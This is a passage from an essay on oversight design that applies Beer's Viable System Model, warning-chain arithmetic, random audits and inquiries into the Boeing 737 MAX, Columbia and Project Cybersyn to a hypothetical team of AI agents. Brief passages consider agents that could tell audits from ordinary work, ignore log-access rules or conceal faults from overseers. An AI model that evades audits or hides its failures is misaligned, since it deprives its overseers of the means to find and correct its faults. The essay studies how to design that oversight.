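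A long chain also blocks false alarms. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this tradeoff in 1986 for organisations that choose between projects. In their "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every decision-maker approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. They assumed that a single number describes each project's quality, and that the decision-makers are equally skilled and make independent errors.

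The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose each of four levels recognises 80% of serious faults and mistakes 20% of harmless oddities for faults. The table shows the average results for a month with 10 serious faults and 1,000 harmless oddities.

| A warning reaches the top if | Serious faults reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| all four levels think it serious | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| at least two do | 9.7 | 181 |
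| at least one does | 10.0 | 590 |

The last two rows are possible only if all four levels can see the evidence. In an ordinary chain, the local overseer sees it first and each higher level sees only what the level below passes on, so the first row applies whether or not anyone chose it.

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Csaszar classified each fund's decision process from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar, and estimated its errors from the later returns of the stocks it bought or passed over. As the model predicts, funds that required more of their managers to agree approved fewer purchases, made fewer bad ones and missed more good ones. This is good evidence that the counting rule matters in practice, even among people who influence one another. But the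 managers were choosing investments, not deciding whether to report their own failures, so the study does not test what happens when people have a motive to stay silent.

A team can use different rules for actions and for warnings. Requiring every level to approve a risky software release keeps bad releases out, but the same rule would also keep out warnings. The clinic team could let any level block a release and let any lead send a warning straight to the engineers. The engineers would then have to deal with something like the 590 false alarms.

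### How long a random audit takes

Downs argued that duplicate channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels look inefficient but are necessary, because without them the people at the top cannot check how much the official channels distort information. Beer's audit channel bypasses those levels by examining the work directly. An auditor who reads a sample of reminders might notice that one went to the wrong person, even though no report has a category for that mistake.

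However, sporadic audits are slow. If auditors inspect a random 2% of units each day, they take 50 days on average to reach a given unit. The chance that they still haven't reached it is 36% after 50 days and 13% after 100. If they notice only half the faults in the units they inspect, they take 100 days on average to find a lasting fault. The day a fault begins may be the only day when finding it matters, and auditors have only a 2% chance of inspecting the unit that day.

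Inspecting units in a fixed order would limit the wait to 50 days, but the units could then predict their turn. Tullock favoured random checks because staff who don't know which part of their work a superior will examine have a reason to do all of it properly. In 1978 the economists Calvo and Wellisz took this idea further, arguing that control loss need not limit the size of a firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this result holds only with "brave additional assumptions", and cite a paper they regard as a mathematical refutation.

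Auditing agents would require particular care with the assumptions that an agent cannot tell an audit from ordinary work and that the prospect of an audit changes how it behaves. People remember what happened to a colleague who failed an audit, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones learns nothing from another agent's failure unless developers use the result to retrain it or change its instructions. Otherwise, random audits detect agents' faults but do not deter them.

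Beer was more optimistic about finding what people hide. In his 1989 paper, he wrote that someone who knew the model could identify about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so. These often included problems people had deliberately concealed, which "tend to signal themselves". His experience is poor evidence for this, because it can't include the concealed problems he never found.

Senior officials may not want a thorough audit either. Downs thought they know that many of their organisation's activities make no sense given its official goals, and that they go to great lengths to avoid attracting outside investigators. Auditors who depend on these officials for access or budget have a reason not to examine those activities.

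### What counts as pain

An algedonic signal can reach an engineer in seconds, but somebody has to decide in advance which events trigger it. The duplicate-charge alarm doesn't go off when reminders go to former partners, because nobody thought to define that as an emergency. If the same people design the reports and the alarms, both will probably omit the same kinds of failure.

Adding alarms covers more cases but produces more false alarms. Suppose the engineers set 200 alarms, and each gives a false alarm one day in a hundred. They will get an average of two false alarms a day. If a real emergency occurs once in 100 days, about one alarm in 200 is real, and the engineers are unlikely to treat the two-hundredth as urgently as the first. Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of false alarms but miss small or early failures. Requiring two independent sensors to agree before each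 alarm sounds would cut the false alarms to about one every 50 days. But if each sensor detects 90% of real emergencies, the pair would detect only 81%.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that ask for permission. People who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The paper links this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise their skills and keep track of the current situation, so they are less prepared when they need to intervene. If the clinic team's alarm wakes an engineer only once a year, the engineer may understand the message but not know the payment code well enough to repair it.

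People outside the team can sometimes report failures that no designer foresaw. A patient's former partner who receives a reminder about the patient's appointment knows that something is wrong. A complaints line can therefore catch failures that reports and preset alarms miss, if the complaint reaches someone who can act on it.

### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws heavily on Beer, describes what he calls an accountability sink, in which an organisation hands a decision over to a rule or procedure. The staff whom an affected person can reach have no power to change the decision, and the person's objection never gets to anyone who does. In one of Davies's examples, KLM airline staff at Schiphol airport in 1999 followed official instructions and put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right import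 papers.

The clinic team could create such a sink without anyone intending it. A patient disputes a cancellation fee with a receptionist, who cannot waive it because the software sets the fees. The payments lead correctly applies the rule in its brief. The engineers could change the rule, but they see only the total fee revenue. Hundreds of patients could make the same valid complaint without it going further than the reception desk.

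Davies argues mainly from cases, so his idea faces an objection that also applies to Beer's model. An investigator can find a rule that somebody hid behind after almost any scandal, so a collection of scandals can't show how often such rules cause failures. Rules that remove discretion also do much good. A receptionist who could waive fees might waive them for friends, or for whoever shouted loudest. And if accountability means blame, increasing it may lead people to hide more failures, as Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests. Davies's account is most convincing as a narrower claim about feedback, namely that people harmed by a rule need a way to reach someone who can change it, whoever is at fault.

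Making someone responsible for agents' work does not ensure that they can oversee it. An engineer who approves 300 agent requests in an eight-hour day has an average of at most 96 seconds for each, but is formally accountable for all of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current practice puts users of AI agents in much the same position. Users are told in guidelines and on-screen messages to review, audit and double-check what the agents do, but the systems give them almost no effective way to do so.

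## Accident inquiries into units that checked their own work

Official inquiries show in detail what happens when a unit oversees its own work and a higher body oversees how well it does so. Nobody designed these organisations on Beer's model, so the cases test only one part of it, delegated self-oversight.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017. The main source on what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The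 Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules. The level above these local overseers was an FAA office in Seattle with about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

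Boeing's staff knew a good deal about the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. After a test flight that June, someone on the representatives' side asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. An engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. Another thought it wasn't, unless a pilot fought the system and gradually ended up with the aircraft badly out of trim, as happened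 in both crashes.

Very little of this reached the FAA. At least four representatives knew of the test pilot's slow response, but the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it, and no rule required them to. In 2013 a representative had also agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, because its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous model. Boeing disputes the committee's account of the 2013 meeting and told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the meeting record, that name was for internal use only.

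Boeing's own chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee that he, too, had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign of MCAS because they flew the aircraft, but the office overseeing Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training did not. The training group agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual at the request of Boeing, which had asked a few hours after approving the redesign. The FAA had originally kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. When it delegated the second, it also rejected the current draft because some information needed correcting. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in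 Max Certification Report* (2019), an international panel that reviewed the certification afterwards concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it properly.

### The direct channel that Boeing's representatives lost

Under an earlier system, individual designees dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA introduced a replacement programme, which it fully implemented in 2009. The new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of inquiries the experts received. This aim was reasonable, since one question a week from each representative would have given each of the 24 engineers about 62 a week.

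However, a representative's concern now had to pass through the company whose schedule it might delay. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports the panel's finding that representatives could contact the FAA office directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The new arrangement limited the regulator's workload but failed the second test, whether serious local failures reach someone able to act.

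The FAA could still inspect Boeing's work directly, as Beer's audit channel requires. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's findings about such programmes were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's certification, three unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. The audits also looked mainly for broken rules. After the first crash, an FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no "noncompliances". More audits for compliance alone will not find a hazard that the rules do not cover.

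It is less certain that a direct channel would have prevented the crashes. The international panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special review, and that the review would probably have exposed the danger. But FAA managers had overruled warnings from their own engineers before. When Boeing was developing the 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing its lithium batteries in a steel container. A former FAA engineer testified that managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided no enclosure was necessary. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

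Even a malfunction in flight failed to alert the people who needed to know. The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next day's crew did not know about the one action that had worked. After their aircraft crashed, the FAA let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

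### How engineers' doubts faded before Columbia's return

NASA's engineers passed on their concerns about the space shuttle Columbia, but the concerns weakened as they moved up the management chain. A piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch on January 16, 2003. The shuttle broke up during its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August described how NASA had handled the foam strike during the flight.

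Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and formed a team to estimate the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but none of the three requests the Board traced produced any images. Managers looked for a mandatory need for the pictures, which the engineers could hardly demonstrate without seeing the wing. The Board pointed out that engineers, who usually had to show that a flight was safe, now had to show that it was unsafe.

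Without images, the team relied partly on a model based on tests with much smaller debris. In the title of one slide, the team wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning a margin of safety. Near the bottom, the slide listed the foam's estimated volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests, which made it 640 times the volume of anything the data covered. A manager who had heard the team's briefing summarised it for the managers running the mission but left out the main uncertainties. The mission managers concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight.

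This could happen without anyone lying. The slide contained the decisive number, but each shorter version kept the conclusion and dropped some of the reasons to doubt it. Requiring every summary to state how far the case lies outside the tested range would have helped, but only because the engineers had already calculated that figure.

NASA also had safety staff who were meant to provide an independent check, but the Board found that they depended on the shuttle programme for resources and said little in the crucial meetings. A channel that bypasses the hierarchy is of little use if staff do not feel free to use it. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek images "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

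### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

For comparison, the Board looked at SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for certifying that its submarines can keep water out and return to the surface. The Navy checks its own vessels, and shipyards and suppliers do the first checks on their own work. SUBSAFE is therefore a case of self-oversight, although the Navy keeps more of the final judgement than the FAA did with the MAX.

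The Navy created the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe joint failed and let in water. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, the whole vessel would have had more than 400 substandard joints, yet the Navy sent it to sea.

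Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has since lost no submarine certified by the SUBSAFE programme. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not fully certified. Submarine design, materials and training also improved over this period, so SUBSAFE can't explain the whole change, but the record is still a long one for a very dangerous environment.

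SUBSAFE differs from the Boeing arrangement mainly in who can approve a departure from the rules and what evidence they need. To show that a weld is sound, a shipyard has to keep what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as test measurements, which outside auditors can inspect. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't waive a requirement alone, because a separate technical authority and a safety office also have a say. If the evidence is missing, the Navy can keep the submarine in port or limit how deep it dives.

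The programme also covers only the parts that keep a submarine watertight and able to surface, and leaves most other equipment to ordinary quality control. This lets auditors examine the critical parts closely. The clinic team could do something similar by requiring raw test results for any change to payments or patient records, and ordinary summaries for the rest. But somebody would still have to decide which changes are critical, and Boeing and the FAA got this decision wrong when they did not class MCAS as safety-critical.

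SUBSAFE has also had a serious failure. According to the US Department of Justice, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines between 1985 and 2017. A colleague eventually noticed. No submarine sank as a result, but throughout that period the Navy had relied on test records from the foundry's own laboratory. Auditors sometimes need to repeat a test as well as read its result, because objective evidence can be falsified by the people who produce it.

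The power to stop work was another difference. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer and senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, told its general manager that the military would pause production if it had such safety problems. Pierson testified that the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The exchange shows that a supervisor who saw a hazard had no power to halt the line, but it does not explain the crashes, because Pierson's concerns were about the factory, not MCAS.

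In December 2020, Congress passed a law to strengthen the representatives' independence. It gave the FAA a say in their appointment and penalised interference with their work. An expert panel created under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, cites an inspector general's audit that found weaknesses in the FAA's own work, which limited its ability to identify and resolve faults in Boeing's production.

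### How far to trust the inquiries

Inquiries are very good at tracing how a failure happened, because investigators can obtain emails that an organisation would never publish and compare them with what its regulator received. In the Boeing case, several bodies reached similar conclusions. Technical staff from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. These inquiries drew on many of the same records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

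They agree much more on the facts than on who was to blame. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which concluded that the FAA had come to serve the industry it regulated. The committee's two leading Republicans responded to an earlier factual timeline from DOT OIG (2020) in a statement carried by AJOT. They stressed that the FAA had followed its process, and that its decisions rested on assumptions "we now know" it must re-evaluate. Both accounts are compatible with a process that worked as designed and still approved a dangerous aircraft.

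A larger weakness is that inquiries begin with an accident, so they do not count the hazards that Boeing's representatives corrected without anyone else hearing of them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated only Boeing's delegation programme, not those of other manufacturers. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so delegation was just as much a part of the successes. This record is weak evidence that the newer programme was safe, because many of the aircraft flying in those years had designs that predated it, and because it excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Neither the inquiries nor the safety record shows how often delegated oversight fails.

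Hindsight can also make the messages about MCAS seem easier to spot than they were. Investigators who know that MCAS caused two crashes can search 600,000 pages for the few messages about it, but in 2016 those messages were among many others that probably led to nothing. If each of the 1,500 representatives had sent the FAA one concern a month, its engineers would have received 18,000 a year and would have had to pick out the handful about MCAS. This is the problem of false alarms again, and restoring a direct channel would not by itself solve it.

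Warnings written before the crashes are less open to this objection. In February 2016, a Boeing representative wrote of having "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". In their report a year later, the unions predicted that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs and did not identify MCAS, but they did describe how the oversight could fail.

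Direct tests after an accident can also be compromised. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that, while the aircraft was being recertified, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Pilots' reaction time was one of the facts Boeing had originally failed to pass on.

Some of these mechanisms depend on human careers, which AI agents do not have. But Boeing's representatives also kept quiet because no rule told them to report, and the FAA's offices failed to combine what each knew. At NASA, doubts were left out as summaries got shorter. None of these failures requires fear or self-interest, so an agent team organised in the same way could repeat them.

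## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

By the end of 1971, Chile's socialist government under President Salvador Allende had nationalised more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. It put them under the State Development Corporation (CORFO), which had no experience of managing the country's most important industries. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer in the corporation's third-highest post, knew Beer's work and wrote to him for advice in July 1971. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), the historian Eden Medina quotes Beer's reply that he would give up any of his other contracts to take part. Beer arrived in November, and he and Flores started the project later named Cybersyn, which was the largest attempt to build Beer's design.

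### One level of a nested design

Cybersyn's design nested plants inside enterprises, enterprises inside sectors such as textiles, sectors inside the four branches of industry, and the branches inside nationalised industry as a whole. Medina's *The State Machine* (2005), which draws on Beer's papers and interviews with the team, describes how the five systems were meant to work at the level of CORFO. The committees that ran the sectors were System One, the telex network and the computer were System Two, and CORFO's general managers were System Three. An operations room and an economic simulator served System Four, and CORFO's executive vice-president was System Five.

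The team had also planned to set up the five systems inside each sector, enterprise and plant, but never did. In *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), Medina adds that the vast majority of state enterprises had no System Four, and that the team's diagram of an enterprise did not match how managers ran one. Cybersyn was therefore a very limited test of recursion. It equipped one level of Beer's model and connected it to ordinary factories. The government appointed the factories' managers, and the governing parties had divided those posts among themselves.

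Chile's national computer centre had four mainframe computers and could spare time on only one for Cybersyn. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage from the 1960s. These machines, which send typed messages over a network, let the team start on a national network without spending scarce foreign currency, as Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from the 2012 book. Factories would send figures by telex to Santiago, where a set of programs called Cyberstride would screen them on the mainframe.

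Engineers visited each enterprise, drew a flow chart of its production and chose about five to seven indicators, such as energy use, stocks of a key raw material and the share of workers present. At that rate, all 420 enterprises in the state and mixed sectors would have sent fewer than 3,000 numbers a day. Medina compares this with a Soviet plan to optimise a whole economy by computer, which researchers found would need about fifty million variables. Beer accepted this much attenuation because he thought that a manager who knew every detail of production would manage worse.

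Cyberstride also turned output figures into ratios, which Beer had defined in *Brain of the Firm*. Suppose a mill spins 8 tonnes of yarn a day. It could spin 10 with its present machines and supplies, and 16 without its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 8/10 = 0.8, its latency is 10/16 = 0.625, and its performance is the product of the two, 0.5. Because the ratios have no units, an official could compare a textile mill with a cement works without understanding either. The ratios also helped to distinguish poor use of existing machines, shown by low productivity, from a need for investment, shown by low latency.

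### The route of one indicator

Attendance was one of the simplest indicators, and the team also used it as a measure of "social unease". Suppose 95% of a textile mill's 3,000 workers are usually present, but one Tuesday only 85% are. The mill sends the figure to CORFO by telex. Staff there punch it onto a card and feed the card into the mainframe.

Cyberstride compares the figure with a forecast from earlier readings and estimates the probability of several explanations. The fall may be a single odd day, a lasting drop to a new level, or the start of a steady or accelerating decline. One reading isn't enough to tell these apart, but each later reading makes some of them more likely than others. If readings came in regularly, the software could warn of a trend before the figure had fallen very far.

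If the figure is outside the range that the engineers set for this mill, an algedonic signal goes only to the enterprise's manager, who then has a fixed period to correct the problem. The engineers had to choose this period for each enterprise, a task that Beer called "designing freedom". If attendance is still abnormal when the period ends, the signal goes to the textile sector committee, then to the branch, and finally to the people responsible for all nationalised industry.

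Meetings would have taken place in the operations room, a hexagonal space with seven fibreglass chairs and screens on the walls. Medina describes its alarm panels in an essay for *How to Design a Revolution* (2024). A person behind the wall would fix to a panel a strip of acrylic tape bearing the name of the enterprise, the indicator and an up or down arrow. Green blocks marked alarms that had reached the enterprise, yellow the sector and red the branch. People in the room would learn that attendance at a mill was down, but not whether the cause was influenza, a lack of buses or a quarrel with the manager.

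Delays in the data limited how short the recovery period could be. Suppose each reading takes two days to process. If the manager solves the problem on the day the alarm arrives, the computer will not show this for two days, so a one-day recovery period would send a solved problem up to the sector committee. If the enterprise and the sector each have three days, a fall on Tuesday triggers an alarm at the mill on Thursday, at the sector on Sunday and at the branch the following Wednesday. Eight days may be soon enough for a slow decline in attendance, but not for a mill about to run out of cotton.

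### What the team built

The parts reached very different stages before the military coup of September 11, 1973.

| Part | Purpose | Stage reached | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry figures and messages | Working from March 1972 | Daily reports and two strikes |
| Cyberstride | Detect abnormal indicators | First printout in March 1972 | Screening figures for CORFO |
| Economic simulator | Try out policies | Experimental models | None in a recorded decision |
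| Operations room | Show data and alarms to a group | Prototype in December 1972 | Visits and demonstrations |

After the first Cyberstride printout, Beer telexed a colleague, "The whole thing was impossible and we did it". The operations room was less successful. Its screens looked like computer displays but showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. When Allende tried the buttons on a chair at the end of December 1972, the wrong slides appeared because the summer heat had disrupted the electronics.

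According to Medina, by May 1973 Cybersyn included 26.7% of the 420 enterprises to some degree, and these produced about half of the sector's revenue. That is about 112 enterprises, a remarkable number for eighteen months' work with one computer. But Medina took the percentage from Allende's annual message to Congress, and his government had reasons to present its own project favourably. "To some degree" may also include enterprises whose managers only sent figures.

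### Late data and busy managers

Medina found that Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each enterprise could send its figures only once a day. Processing on the first mainframe then took two to three days, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Even so, the figures were far more recent than the government's earlier ones, which took about six months to collect. After October 1972, CORFO staff used the network to write a daily report on production, transport and shortages for the presidential palace, with data only a few days old.

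In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes he later expanded after reading Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Cyberstride a flop at its original purpose of detecting problems early, because measurements took too long to reach somebody who could use them. This is consistent with Medina's evidence. A three-day-old report is a great improvement for an economic planner, but a factory manager will usually have noticed a stopped machine by then.

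Managers therefore had little reason to send data. Medina reports that reminding them to do so every day frustrated the team even more than the slow computer did. Juan Francisco Sánchez, who helped run the textile sector from CORFO, recalled that "our urgencies were brutal" and that he had no patience with requests for daily figures. In April 1973 Tomás Kohn, an engineer who had modelled several textile mills, wrote to Beer that he hadn't seen a single manager "really motivated by the central concept". He wrote that people accepted the work as long as it gave them tools for more effective traditional management.

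There was at least one exception. Raimundo Beca, who managed the appliance maker MADEMSA, remembered that charting its indicators motivated the workers, who used the figures as a basis for rewards. But Beca also directed the national computer centre, and the factory stopped work on Cybersyn after he left. If the practice of basing rewards on the figures had spread, it would have made false reporting a problem. Shalizi points out that Cybersyn depended on honest figures, which factories could have altered to hide trouble or to get easier targets. Cybersyn may have avoided this largely because too little depended on its figures.

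### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972, forty thousand truck owners stopped work to protest against the government, and shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. Strikers blocked roads, and food, fuel and raw materials ran short. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. The centres were connected by telex machines, many of which the team had already installed for Cybersyn.

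Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. The government learned from them which roads were open, where supplies were low and which trucks it could still use. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks that remained loyal. Medina reports that Cybersyn's staff and people outside the project agree that it helped the government survive until the strike ended on November 2.

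Beer took the strike as a reason to extend cybernetics much further. In a report that December, he proposed regulating the distribution and consumption of goods as well as their production. But Flores, who had run the command centres, no longer believed Cybersyn could deal with inflation, hoarding or the threat of violence, though he still thought it useful. He later said the operations room was "not going to stop tanks and planes".

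Shalizi accepts that the telex network bought the government time and a better bargaining position. But he argues that the government used the network during the strike without Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He also points out that the strike ended with a political compromise in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet.

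A defender of Beer could reasonably say the command centres resembled self-governing units, since each dealt with its own field and a central group dealt with what remained. But most emergency services divide their work in a similar way, and nobody needed Beer's model to think of it. Shalizi's reading fits the evidence better. The strike shows the value of fast communication between people with authority to act, which the project did provide. It is little evidence of whether software can decide what those people need to hear.

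The messages also differed from Cybersyn's usual data because they were not limited to predefined indicators. An official could type that strikers had blocked a particular bridge, although no engineer had ever made bridges an indicator. The network was most useful when it carried whatever people thought important, but this required government staff to read thousands of messages. Using Cyberstride would have spared them most of the reading, but they would not have learned about the bridge from it.

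### The head start that enterprises never got

Beer told an audience in February 1973 that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power", but the press described the project very differently. In January, the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", and a Chilean opposition magazine later announced that the government "controls us by computation". These reports greatly exaggerated what the system could do, since Cyberstride could not issue orders and nobody could have run a factory from Santiago with seven numbers a day.

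A government can interfere in a factory without knowing much about it. Beer meant the recovery period to prevent this by giving an enterprise time to solve a problem before anyone above it knew. In practice, the staff did not follow this rule. According to a passage of Medina's book that Shalizi quotes, they alerted the enterprise, CORFO's central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered the results going to the telex room without notice to the enterprise's manager. These accounts differ on whether the enterprise was told at all, but it was not told first in either.

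The rule was easy to break because every figure went to the centre before anyone screened it. CORFO's staff had to refrain from looking at, or acting on, information they already had. Shalizi notes that modern technology would make it easy to give each factory manager an anomaly detector. A designer could go further and keep the results at the factory until the recovery period ended. The enterprise's freedom would then depend less on the staff's restraint, but the centre would have to rely on the enterprise to run the detector honestly, which is the weakness that Boeing's regulator discovered.

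An agent team faces the same choice. In the clinic team, a rule gives the payments subteam an hour to fix its own faults. If the coordinating agent can read every log as it is written, the rule is only an instruction that it could ignore. Keeping the logs within the subteam for that hour makes the rule harder to break, but it also makes any concealment by the lead harder to detect.

### Ulrich's critique

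Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, raised a more basic objection in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). He distinguished designing a tool from designing a social system. Beer's model describes how an organisation can control itself, but people in a social system have their own purposes and can question the organisation's. Variety is a count of the states they could be in, and it leaves out what those states mean to them. According to Ulrich, a design that makes an organisation viable may therefore serve an oppressive government as well as a democratic one.

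Beer had seen part of this danger. In April 1973 he warned that if people took Cybersyn apart and used only some of its tools, these "could become instruments of oppression". That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. He believed the complete design would protect freedom and only fragments of it were dangerous. Ulrich's argument applies to the complete design too, because the five functions don't determine whose purposes System Five should represent.

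Beer published a reply in 1983. He also addressed the question of purpose in his 1989 paper, where he recalled explaining the model to Allende. When he reached System Five, which he had assumed was the president, Allende told him that it was the people. Beer conceded that the choice of System Five depends heavily on who is looking and what purpose they see in the organisation, but he argued that the model "does not create the problems that it makes explicit".

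This is a good defence of the model as a way to think about an organisation, but a weaker one of a working system, where alarms have to go to somebody in particular. Cybersyn's alarms went to CORFO, regardless of what Allende called System Five. The closest thing to a channel for the people was Beer's plan to put meters in a sample of homes so that viewers could show how pleased they were with a political broadcast. The team built only a few prototypes. Even with a meter in every home, people could have reacted to the government's proposals but not made their own.

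### The workers' part

Allende had asked Beer for a system that encouraged workers to participate, and Beer wanted them to help model their own factories. He wrote that nobody could model a plant better than someone who had worked there all their life. Involving workers also made sense in cybernetic terms, because they know about faults and bottlenecks that a visiting engineer would miss.

Medina examined the Yarur textile mill in Santiago, which should have been a favourable case. Its roughly 3,000 workers had forced its nationalisation in April 1971 and soon had elected committees. At one meeting they rejected the mill's annual financial report as too technical and demanded one they could understand. Yet Patricio Taulis, who managed the mill's finances, said its workers knew nothing about Cybersyn and that he sent the indicators to CORFO himself. Kohn, who built the model of the mill, called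 his approach "fairly technocratic" and dealt with managers and engineers.

Another engineer remembered describing the project in general terms to groups of forestry and construction workers, who liked the idea. But three decades later, Medina used union meetings and advertisements to look for workers who had used the system or heard of it at the time, and found none. Some may have forgotten, but the engineers' accounts also support her finding. At a meeting in July 1972, textile workers complained that the sector committee ruled from above and relied too much on technicians. Cybersyn gave that committee more information without giving workers a new way to respond to the committee.

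This is at most weak evidence against Beer's model, because the team left out the part he thought essential. It does suggest that people who are short of time will build the technology and leave out the sharing of decisions. A telex machine or a program can be ready in months, and its builders can show that it works. Persuading managers to share decisions takes longer and threatens the people whose help the builders need.

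### Applying the three tests

Cybersyn can't show whether each overseer's load stays bounded, because the staff never ran it with all the enterprises and a working recovery period. The design could have kept the load small. If all 3,000 indicators had been in use and each had given a false alarm one day in a hundred, enterprises would have received about thirty false alarms a day. If they had cleared nine in ten within the recovery period, about three a day would have reached the sector committees. The 2,000 messages a day during the strike don't show how well the design limited the load, because they bypassed the filter.

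More evidence exists on whether serious failures reached someone able to act in time. Cyberstride did badly, since its alarms were late and there is little sign that managers used them. The telex network did much better in October 1972, because people with authority were waiting for the messages. During a second truck owners' strike in August 1973, the network again showed which roads were open and which trucks were available, but it could not stop the opposition from attacking those trucks.

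The plant indicators failed to detect problems that appear in no single unit. They measured mainly physical production, while Chile's worst economic problems included inflation, hoarding and a lack of foreign credit. Prices rose by 183% between March 1972 and March 1973. A mill could have met all its targets while shops had no cloth because traders were hoarding it. Beer later wrote that the project's model "could not adequately represent changes that had come about" under Allende.

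The economic simulator was meant to cover such problems, so it is the missing part that matters most here. By September 1972 its team had a tentative model of the whole economy, but Beer recorded that nobody was anxious to rely on the results. The coup ended the work a year later, before anyone could learn whether a better version would have helped.

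## Later organisations built on Beer's model and on nested circles

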